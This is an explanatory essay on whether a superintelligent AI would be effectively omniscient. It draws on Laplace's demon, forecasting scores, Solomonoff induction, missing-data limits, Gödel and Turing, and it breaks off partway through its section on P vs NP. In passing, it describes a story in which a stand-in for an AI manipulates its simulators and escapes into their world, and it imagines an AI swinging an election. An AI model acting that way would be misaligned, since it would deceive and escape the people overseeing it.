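# Would superintelligent AI become effectively omniscient?

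## What would it mean for an AI to be effectively omniscient?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability, including that of large expert groups, in virtually all domains. Omniscience is knowledge of every truth, including truths about the future. Discussions of advanced AI sometimes conflate the two, on the reasoning that a system with enough intelligence could work out almost anything, from the cure for a disease to what a government will do next year. Whether it could depends partly on facts about physics, mathematics and forecasting, and partly on what "almost anything" means.

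Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how much ability they require. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post by Heninger and Johnson (2023) for the research group AI Impacts, requires the most: arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, within the laws of physics. This definition is useful for studying limits because no weaker system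 can do what such a system cannot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the standard definition, which comes mostly from the philosophy of religion: a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. No machine will come near that, because the true propositions include the number of hydrogen atoms in every star and the exact words of every conversation in ancient Rome. The claim worth examining is that an AI could be effectively omniscient, meaning that it would have near-certain, correct answers to nearly every question that matters to its aims. An AI trying to swing an election could ignore the hydrogen atoms, but it would need to know how millions of voters would react to a speech that nobody had yet given. Even this weaker standard is therefore very demanding, at least for an agent with large aims in a world full of people.

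### Laplace's intellect

The classic picture of complete foresight comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In his 1814 essay, translated as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), he imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it, and could analyse these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. His model was astronomy, in which Edmond Halley had correctly predicted that a comet would return around the turn of 1759. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference between them is our ignorance.

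In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) divide the demon's power into three abilities. It can observe the exact starting state of a system, it knows the true equations for how that state changes, and it can solve those equations for any future time, arbitrarily fast.

The demon also has to be outside the world it predicts. A predictor inside the world would have to predict itself too, which means simulating its own computation, along with everything else, faster than that computation runs. The Foresight Institute's *Visualizing the Cosmic All* notes that anything trying to predict its own universe must predict a computer with exactly as much processing power as itself. A related difficulty affects AIXI, a mathematical ideal of machine intelligence that Genewein and colleagues use as the theoretical upper limit. AIXI treats every computable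 world as a hypothesis, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains it. Recent theoretical work extends the framework to agents that are part of their environment.

Laplace did not expect anyone to build the demon. He wrote that human minds would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2026) calls the demon a straw man that Laplace set up to explain why people, who lack its advantages, need probability. That reading fits the text, because the passage opens a book about how to reason without certainty.

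The demon needs data, laws and computation, but not every kind of knowledge requires all three. Knowing facts about the present and the past requires data. If someone burned the only copy of a letter and nobody remembers it, even the most intelligent reader may be unable to recover the wording. Working out logical consequences requires only computation. The rules of chess already settle whether White can force a win, so observing the world would not help. Knowing every logical consequence of what one already knows is called logical omniscience. Predicting the future requires data, laws and computation. A system could therefore be extraordinary at mathematics but only somewhat better than people at predicting a coup.

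### Near-certainty or the best available estimate

The claim that a superintelligence could "work out almost anything" can mean two things. On the strong reading, which is effective omniscience, the AI would be nearly certain, and correct, about almost every question of interest. The weak reading is that its estimates would be as good as the obtainable evidence allows. It may then still be unsure about a great deal, because the evidence on many questions may be thin.

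An example in Laplace's essay shows the difference between intelligence and knowledge. One of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white. Someone is about to draw a ball from urn C. With no further information, the chance that it is black is one third. Learning that A holds white balls raises the chance to one half, and learning that B does too makes it certain. A superintelligence that knew only the set-up would also have to answer one third, however long it thought. To do better, it would need more information, which it could get by looking into the urns.

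Frigg and colleagues offer a grander version. They give the demon a Senior Apprentice, who has the same exact laws and unlimited computation but whose observations contain small errors. In a chaotic system, where small differences grow quickly, she cannot say which state will come about. She can take the whole range of starting states that fit her observations, run it forward under the true laws, and report how probable each outcome is. Nobody with her information could improve on those probabilities, so she is effectively omniscient on the weak reading but not on the strong one.

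But the Senior Apprentice has a large advantage over any real AI because the demon gave her the correct laws. The Freshman Apprentice works with laws that are very slightly wrong, and in Frigg and colleagues' simulation, his forecasts eventually gave high probability to things that did not happen. A superintelligence would have to infer its laws from evidence, so it would probably fall somewhere between the two. Intelligence alone therefore might not be enough to satisfy even the weak reading.

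Theologians arrived at a similar distinction by another route. Many philosophers have worried that if God already knows what a person will do, the person is not free to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one response, that God knows only the probabilities of possible futures. It also describes Bruce Langtry's proposal that a being can count as omniscient without knowing every truth, as long as its ignorance is not due to a defect in its own cognitive capacities. This is close to the weak reading, on which any remaining ignorance is due to the situation rather than the knower.

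AI alignment researchers use a further standard, epistemic efficiency, which compares the AI only with people. An AI is epistemically efficient relative to humans if no human can predict the direction of its errors. Such an AI might estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in a star poorly, but nobody could reliably say beforehand that its estimate would be too high. This standard is easier to meet than the weak reading, because an AI's estimates could be much less accurate than the evidence would allow even if no human could correct them.

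### What more evidence can and cannot remove

The weak reading depends on the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence or better reasoning would remove, and irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which no obtainable evidence or reasoning would remove.

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less fixed than the definitions suggest. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that what counts as irreducible often depends on the model in use, because noise in a simple model can turn out to be structure in one that tracks more variables. A coin toss is pure chance to someone who only counts heads and tails, but much more predictable to someone who films the thumb with a high-speed camera. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds that a single observation from a new source can remove ignorance that no amount of data from the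 original source would. If a thermometer always reads two degrees high, for example, a million more readings from it will not expose the fault, but one reading from a good thermometer will.

Both points count in a superintelligence's favour. Some of what people now attribute to chance may be structure that nobody has modelled. A system that chose its own measurements could also learn facts that more of the usual data would never contain.

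By contrast, if every trace of the burned letter is gone, uncertainty about its wording is irreducible in the sense used here, because no obtainable evidence can recover it. This holds even though the wording is a fact with no randomness in it, which Laplace's demon would know. Anyone living in a perfectly deterministic universe could therefore still face a lot of irreducible uncertainty.

A question's predictive ceiling is the best accuracy any forecaster could reach with obtainable evidence. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling or, for tasks other than forecasting, the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson note that headroom can be small either because people already perform nearly perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or because the task is so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly at it.

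### Scoring a forecaster who cannot be certain

If the best possible forecast is often a probability, we can't judge an AI simply by whether it was "right". One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone isn't enough, however, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show whether rain is more likely tomorrow than on any other day.

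The Brier score, which dates from 1950, captures both honesty and knowledge. It is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take an event with a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The first result comes up 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the expected score is 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Other forecasts for the same event do worse:

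| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The algebra in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the general rule. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, and can bring it to zero by forecasting exactly q. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. For a 70% event it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the minimum expected Brier score even for a superintelligence confined to the same evidence. Because any forecast other than q makes the expected score worse, statisticians call the Brier score strictly proper. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that forecasters therefore do best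 on average by reporting what they really believe. Some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score and makes the minimum in this example 0.42.

Better evidence can lower the minimum score a forecaster can expect. Suppose half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds of day apart says 50% every day and expects a score of 0.25. A forecaster whose barometer distinguishes them says 90% or 10% accordingly and expects 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference of 0.16, which statisticians call resolution, comes entirely from knowing more. Laplace's demon, which knows each day whether it will rain, scores zero.

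In a deterministic world, every event has a chance of either 0 or 1 for the demon, so the "true chance of 70%" in the first example describes what the obtainable evidence supports. The 0.21 is a real limit only if no further obtainable evidence would separate the likely cases from the unlikely ones. A forecaster who averages 0.21 may be at that limit or may lack useful evidence, such as a barometer reading, and the score doesn't show which. This makes it hard to say how far the best forecasters, human or AI, are from the limit.

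### Who thinks a superintelligence would know almost everything?

Few people defend the claim that an AI could be strictly omniscient. The idea appears mostly as an assumption in scenarios or as a view that critics attribute to others. Heninger and Johnson write that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence's power to be practically unbounded, and they reconstruct two reasons for this. One is that it would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the maximum of possible intelligence. The other is that AI already outperforms people at some tasks, so it might come to do so at nearly all of them. Both reasons rest on a Laplacean picture of the world, in which there are regularities everywhere that a sufficiently intelligent agent could exploit.

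The Foresight Institute post traces the idea of an effectively omniscient AI to fiction. In E. E. Smith's *Lensman* novels, a superintelligent race predicts five years in advance that a kitten will jump onto the lap of a man in a barber's chair, causing the barber to scratch him. The post's author has the impression that people who fear an AI takeover have been reading Smith. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development, of assuming that greater intelligence and speed translate directly into "omnipotent control".

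These descriptions come from opponents, which is a reason to trust them somewhat less. The charge in Reason is also about control, which takes more than knowledge. Many people who expect AI to become enormously capable reject omniscience outright. In a comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* at the forum LessWrong, for example, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted both that there is ample room for AI to surpass humans and that a superintelligence would not know everything. At the other extreme, *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) contends that superintelligent machines might predict the future only marginally better than people do.

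Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the middle position. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they also state that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Their table of limits begins with physics: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and caps on how fast matter can compute and how much information a finite region can hold. Building things takes time, as do experiments that no simulation can replace. Measurements have finite precision and knowledge of the world is incomplete, which limits both prediction and control. Finally, some mathematical problems need impractical amounts of computation, and others have no general method of solution. Compared with Laplace's list, the table covers data and computation thoroughly but has no entry for the predictor's place inside the world, which the paper raises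 only when it discusses AIXI.

Genewein and colleagues warn against reading much into the table, because such limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. In their example, a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching a game tree far too large for any computer, but very strong play needs only a tiny fraction of that search. To rule out a concrete feat, one would have to show both that the problem is hard and that it has no good approximate solution, and theory offers much less help with the second. They suspect that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find it and run it.

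## How much could a superintelligence work out from little evidence?

How much a reasoner can know depends on what evidence it can get and how well it uses that evidence. The strongest case for near-omniscience is that people may extract only a tiny part of the information in the evidence they already have. If so, a superintelligence could learn far more than people have from the same measurements and images, and might be able to answer many questions that seem to need new evidence.

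### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky made this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes are less evenly spaced when viewed through telescopes in high orbit, so something seems to have timed them for Earth. Brighter and dimmer could stand for 1 and 0, and most of the world's scientists start looking for a pattern.

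The sequence is very repetitive. The bits fall into groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are similar. After 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, the message starts to roughly repeat itself, which suggests a grid with rows of 512 groups. The message stops after a month and a half, leaving a grid of 512 by 256 groups. That is 4,194,304 bits, about as much data as a small photograph.

Years later, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, teachers show bright students only the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224. Ten years after the first grid, a second arrives. It fits the idea that objects in the five-dimensional space moved slightly, but looks nothing like the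 next step predicted by any leading automaton theory. Physicists write down equations of motion, then have to revise them heavily when the third grid shows how the speeds change. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

The humans eventually learn that the alien senders are slow and not very bright, and are probably running Earth as a simulation. They work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and build nanomachines in the aliens' world. This takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the aliens. The humans in the story represent an AI, and the aliens represent us.

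Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. An ideal Bayesian reasoner updates its probabilities correctly on all its evidence. Yudkowsky claims that such a reasoner, watching a falling apple by webcam, would have thought of general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time) by the third frame. The theory might rank below Newtonian mechanics, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". The reasoner might even guess it from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. Yudkowsky does not claim that the reasoner would favour general relativity or know that it was true.

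Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Ten perfectly informative bits could therefore pick out one possibility from 1,024 equally likely ones, twenty could pick out one from about a million, and four million could pick out one from a number of possibilities more than a million digits long. In practice, most bits are far less informative. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit that is uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. He argues that the limit is still far above anything the scientists in his story achieve. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to it.

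### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky takes this limit from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. As data arrive, programs that gave those data a low probability lose weight, and programs that ruled them out lose all of it. The method then forecasts the next piece of data by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' forecasts.

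*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates the preference for simplicity with a man called Fred, who walks past houses 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4. The numbers also fit a rule in which 1 is followed by the primes, so the next house would be 5. Suppose the program for this rule is 10 bits longer than the one for ordinary counting. Fred should then think the rule 1,024 times less likely, and the first three houses don't change that ratio, because both rules predicted them. His friend Scott, who has seen that the next house is 5, has more reason to suspect primes. But Scott also knows how streets usually work, so he may still think it more likely that number 4 is missing.

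The method's main attraction is a theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978. Suppose a source produces a string of bits, possibly with some randomness, and a computer program could calculate its probabilities. Before each bit, there is a true probability μ that it will be a 1, and Solomonoff induction gives an estimate M. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the bound:

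expected total of (M − μ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For a 1,000-bit source, the expected total squared error is at most 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347, however many predictions are made. Over the first million predictions, the average is at most 0.00035 per prediction, so the estimate typically differs from the true probability by less than two percentage points.

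The guarantee is much weaker for short runs. Someone who always says 50% is never more than 0.5 from the true probability, so their squared error is at most 0.25 per bit. They would need at least 1,386 bits to accumulate an error of 347, and until then the theorem doesn't guarantee better predictions than theirs. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

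The estimates converge on the true probabilities, not on the outcomes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the example of a weather forecaster, whose stated chance of rain should approach the true chance. If the source is a fair coin, Solomonoff induction's estimate soon settles near 50% and stays there forever. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the estimate and q is the true probability. The theorem limits the total of the first term, but the second remains at 0.25 for every toss. If a source has no randomness, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, so estimates that converge on them also converge on the outcomes. For a 1,000-bit source like this, the method makes at most about 1,000 wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs.

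Marcus Hutter built AIXI by adding actions and goals to Solomonoff induction. AIXI gives more weight to simpler possible worlds and rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-term reward. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores without being told to. When it is uncertain how the world works, informative actions tend to lead to more reward later, so it takes them until it is certain enough. Unlike the reasoner at the webcam, AIXI could pick up the apple to learn more about it.

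No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff induction exactly, because neither is computable. Brute-force approximations to AIXI exist, but they need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each further gain. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless suggest that training a very large model to predict internet text can count as a rough approximation to universal prediction, which improves with scale.

Another difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so the choice of language makes little difference with a lot of data, but it could matter enormously with three frames of video. A 1,000-bit difference in length changes the starting odds by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and whether general relativity looks simple could depend on which mathematics the language already includes.

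### What a few frames contain

A computational physicist who writes as titotal challenged the apple claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He took it to mean that a superintelligence could deduce from three frames of the apple that Newtonian gravity is highly probable, and from one frame each of an apple and some grass that general relativity is fairly likely. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal acknowledges that other readings are possible. Even a monkey at a typewriter could produce the right equations, so he chose a reading that requires the reasoner to have learned something it can use.

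He concedes that a reasoner could learn a lot from the first few images. A single frame rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple rotates slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre shift more than those near its edges, some marks vanish at one side, and new ones appear at the other. From this, a reasoner could infer a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame could show that the apple's speed is changing. But the gains soon shrink. Once the reasoner has established that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing. A large image can also contain very little information, as a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on does.

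In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but a video of falling apples gives almost no evidence about whether they do. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If no other force acted on them, each would move a little over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect his argument. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, but he needed a purpose-built balance, a 160 kg ball and an enclosure to keep out the slightest draught.

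The camera does show that objects accelerate downwards at the same rate, but many theories fit that. The ground might push or pull everything equally, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might simply fall by nature. The Newtonian explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, and a reasoner who prefers simplicity would not readily assume one. The frames also can't show whether gravity weakens with the square of distance, with the cube or not at all. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. The classic evidence includes a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 0.01 degrees per century and the bending of starlight near the sun by about 0.0005 degrees.

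At the end, titotal reveals that both of his pictures were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity, so nobody could have correctly deduced either theory from the images.

One of several objections from readers on the forum LessWrong was that general relativity may not be much more complicated than Newton's theory. Solomonoff induction measures the length of a theory's description and ignores how hard the theory is to compute, and Einstein's equations are short for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. titotal agreed that general relativity could count as the simplest theory given everything Einstein knew about light and motion. But a reasoner with three frames wouldn't know those things, and for a falling apple, constant downward acceleration is simpler than either theory.

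Another objection was that the laws of physics can be described in so few bits that a few megabytes of image could be enough to identify them. But a hypothesis that explains the picture must also describe a camera, a planet and an apple tree, which probably takes far more bits than the laws do. Some readers also argued that titotal had overlooked clues such as shadows and refraction, which might lead to a theory of light and from there to relativity. He replied that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

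Yudkowsky's narrow claim may well be right. A mind that had explored most of mathematics would have general relativity on its list of candidate theories, and three frames would not rule it out. But they would not rule out rival theories either, so the mind would still be far from the near-certain answers that effective omniscience requires. One of titotal's most persistent critics did not defend the three-frame claim and considered it irrelevant to the larger question of what a superintelligence could do.

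A real AI would start with far more evidence than three frames. Astronomers can tell what a star is made of from its light, and can detect a planet from a slight, regular dimming of its star. They need so little data because, as titotal pointed out, they already know a great deal from experiments on Earth. An AI trained on human science would have the same advantage, and would probably recognise the apple, its planet and the relevant physics from a single frame. Most of the evidence for its conclusions would come from past experiments recorded in its training data.

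### When the evidence fits a range of answers

Even a large body of relevant evidence may leave a question open. Economists call this an identification problem when no amount of additional data of the same kind would remove the uncertainty. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) use the most familiar case, missing data, to test the idea that enough intelligence could overcome such problems.

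Suppose researchers ask 1,000 randomly chosen people whether they support a policy. Of these, 800 reply, and 480 of them (60%) say yes. Support among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 48%, if the 200 who did not reply all oppose the policy, to 68%, if they all support it. The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of people did not reply, so surveying a million people with the same response rate would not narrow it.

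Only additional assumptions or a different kind of evidence can narrow the range:

| What the researchers assume about people who did not reply | Possible support in the population |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% to 68% |
| Their support is within 10 points of the repliers' 60% | 58% to 62% |
| Their support is the same as the repliers' | 60% |

Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Nothing in the 800 answers shows which row of the table is right. In a May 2024 US poll that Dominitz and Manski analysed, 54.4% of respondents backed Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about the rest, the poll shows only that his support was between 0.7% and 99.4%.

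Cause and effect raise the same difficulty. When a patient takes drug A, nobody can observe what drug B would have done for them instead. An ideal randomised trial can still estimate the average difference between the drugs, because chance alone decides who takes which. But in real trials some patients drop out or ignore their instructions, and for many questions about societies nobody can run a trial at all.

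Solomonoff's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns predictions of the next observation. Given survey replies, the method would become excellent at predicting further replies, but the theorem guarantees nothing about people who never reply, because they never enter the data. The method would still produce an estimate for them, but that estimate would rest on the assumption that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Dominitz and Manski reject this assumption, saying they know of no serious foundation for it. Their criticism doesn't affect the theorem's error bound, which holds for any computable source, however complicated. It does apply where the data cannot correct a wrong starting assumption, as with the people who never reply.

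A superintelligence might still narrow the range more than human researchers could. It could find tax records or old surveys that covered some of the people who didn't respond, or use its knowledge of other populations to choose better assumptions. Dominitz and Manski doubt that current machine learning is moving toward this. They found that published methods mostly fill in missing values by assuming that the missing people resemble the rest. That is evidence about standard techniques. They did not test how well any AI system reasons about missing data, and an AI could, for example, apply the bounds in Manski's own papers. They also allow that a future form of AI might find an approach that nobody can now imagine. Their doubts about machine learning may therefore soon be out of date, but better AI would not change the arithmetic of the survey.

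It is possible to make a sensible decision without knowing the answer. Someone who had to name a single figure for the survey could choose 58%, the midpoint of the widest range, and be wrong by at most 10 points, which would be good enough for many purposes.

### The supply of reliable information

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends the problem from particular surveys to knowledge in general. He argues that more reasoning helps greatly with well-structured problems such as proving theorems, but less with societies, markets or the weather, partly because reliable information is limited. In one of his examples, police statistics combined with economic data may show roughly when and where crimes are likely, but not which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has reliable minute-by-minute data on people's feelings and circumstances.

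Heylighen also thinks that the recent jump in AI's abilities depended on a stock of knowledge that will be hard to replenish. Over thousands of years, people observed the world, tested their ideas and condensed the results into texts, which language models then absorbed quickly. Going much further requires new data from instruments and experiments. An AI that rewrites its own code may reason better, but it doesn't learn any new facts about the outside world by doing so.

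This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could work out everything by thought alone, but it is less persuasive against an AI that can gather evidence. Heylighen believes that no independent AI could acquire the necessary data by itself, and that people and machines will have to do so together. Yet an AI that controlled laboratories, cameras and robots could collect data itself, although its experiments would still take time. His crime example also depends partly on what people currently record. Phones and other sensors could capture much more about individuals' lives, with a great loss of privacy.

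Heylighen himself accepts that neural networks may discover patterns that people have missed, such as the molecular factors behind different cancers. The economist Noah Smith goes further in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He grants that limited data and chaos restrict what any intelligence can learn, but suggests that there may also be what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that technology could exploit but that are too complex and diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. Language is his main example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human communication and made slow progress, whereas language models learned to write fluently without anyone fully understanding how. Smith wonders whether economies, societies or turbulent air have similar regularities.

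Some of the evidence for such patterns may already exist but not have been collected. According to Smith, nobody fully knows how the German company Zeiss makes its extraordinarily smooth mirrors, not even its employees, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among them. He imagines refiners of rare earth metals using smart glasses and gloves to record everything their workers do, and filling their plants with sensors. An AI could then combine the records and suggest improvements to test. Having to share knowledge through speech and writing limits how diffuse a pattern a group of people can piece together. An AI that processed all the records at once would not have that limit.

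So far, cloud laws are a conjecture with one very good example. That example, language, is unusually favourable because people had already written down an enormous amount of it. Solomonoff's bound suggests why the amount of data matters. A diffuse regularity takes a long program to describe, and the bound on total error grows in proportion to the program's length. For a source that takes a billion bits to describe, the bound rises from 347 to about 347 million. An ideal reasoner could still learn such a source, but it might need a vast number of observations. If most of what people don't yet understand about societies is of this kind, a superintelligence could discover a great deal that they never would, but probably not from as little evidence as a few frames of video.

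## Could it know everything that follows from what it already knows?

Limited evidence would matter less if the answers an AI needed already followed from facts it had, as many answers do. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine whether a given 500-digit number is prime, and a public encryption key often determines the matching secret key.

A logically omniscient reasoner would immediately know everything that follows from what it already knows. No person is like that, but philosophers and economists often build theories around reasoners who are. In the standard logic of knowledge, someone knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that fits what they know. A theorem is true in every possible world, so everyone in the theory knows every theorem. Probability theory has the same feature, because its axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. An economist's ideal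 trader is therefore certain of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π without calculating it.

The assumption keeps the mathematics simple, because agents who have already done all possible reasoning can change their minds only when they get new evidence. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice relies on the assumption, pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. AIXI also has logical omniscience built in, which is one reason no computer can run it.

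A real machine has to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, much as it does to the weather. Genewein and colleagues list one way of doing so, a 2016 framework called logical induction, among the alternatives to AIXI. A program gives each mathematical statement a probability and keeps revising it, so that no efficient strategy for betting at those odds can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The program learns to give each possible value of a digit of π about 10% when it has had no time to compute that digit. This uncertainty is epistemic, since more computation would remove it.

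### Questions that no general method can settle

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. They could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input and follows three steps:

1. Use H to find out whether the given program would stop if it ran on its own text.
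2. If H's output is "stops", loop forever.
3. If H's output is "runs forever", stop.

When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it leaves open whether someone can work out what a particular program will do. Engineers often prove that a program stops, and when one does stop, anyone can confirm it by waiting. But some individual programs are very hard to predict. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that tests these numbers in turn and stops at the first failure will stop only if the conjecture is false, so working out whether it stops would settle the conjecture.

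A superintelligence running on a computer would be a program, so it could not do what H was supposed to do. Neither could a human brain, if a computer could in principle simulate it. Most researchers think a computer could, although Genewein and colleagues note that the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.) Turing's result helps explain why such gaps exist. If a system proved only truths and could settle whether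 any given program stops, a computer could go through all possible proofs in order until it found the relevant one. The computer could then determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

A statement that can't be proved or disproved in one formal system may be provable in a stronger one, though the stronger system will leave other statements undecided. An AI could keep adopting new axioms, but it would need a reason to trust them other than a proof from the old ones.

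The Busy Beaver numbers show roughly where the gaps begin. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any simple computing machine with n internal states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. Mathematicians proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870. In 2016, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that ZFC, the axioms most mathematicians use, cannot settle the value of BB(8000) if ZFC is consistent. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that a burst of AI-assisted work in October 2026 lowered that figure from 8000 to 230. The smallest n for which ZFC cannot settle BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 230.

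Turing's and Gödel's theorems rule out strict logical omniscience, but they are a much weaker objection to effective omniscience, which covers only the questions that matter to an agent's aims. Few agents would ever need to know the busy beaver number BB(230), for example.

### The cost of an answer

The computing time needed to find proofs is a more practical obstacle. In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that searches for proofs. As the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 recounts in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Gödel observed that if finding a proof of length n took only about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their thinking about yes-or-no questions entirely to the machine.

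Stephen Cook made the underlying question precise in 1971. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking one assignment is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments.

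| Variables (n) | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 300 | 90,000 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including the search for proofs up to a given length. Such a method would mean that P equals NP, but most experts believe none exists.

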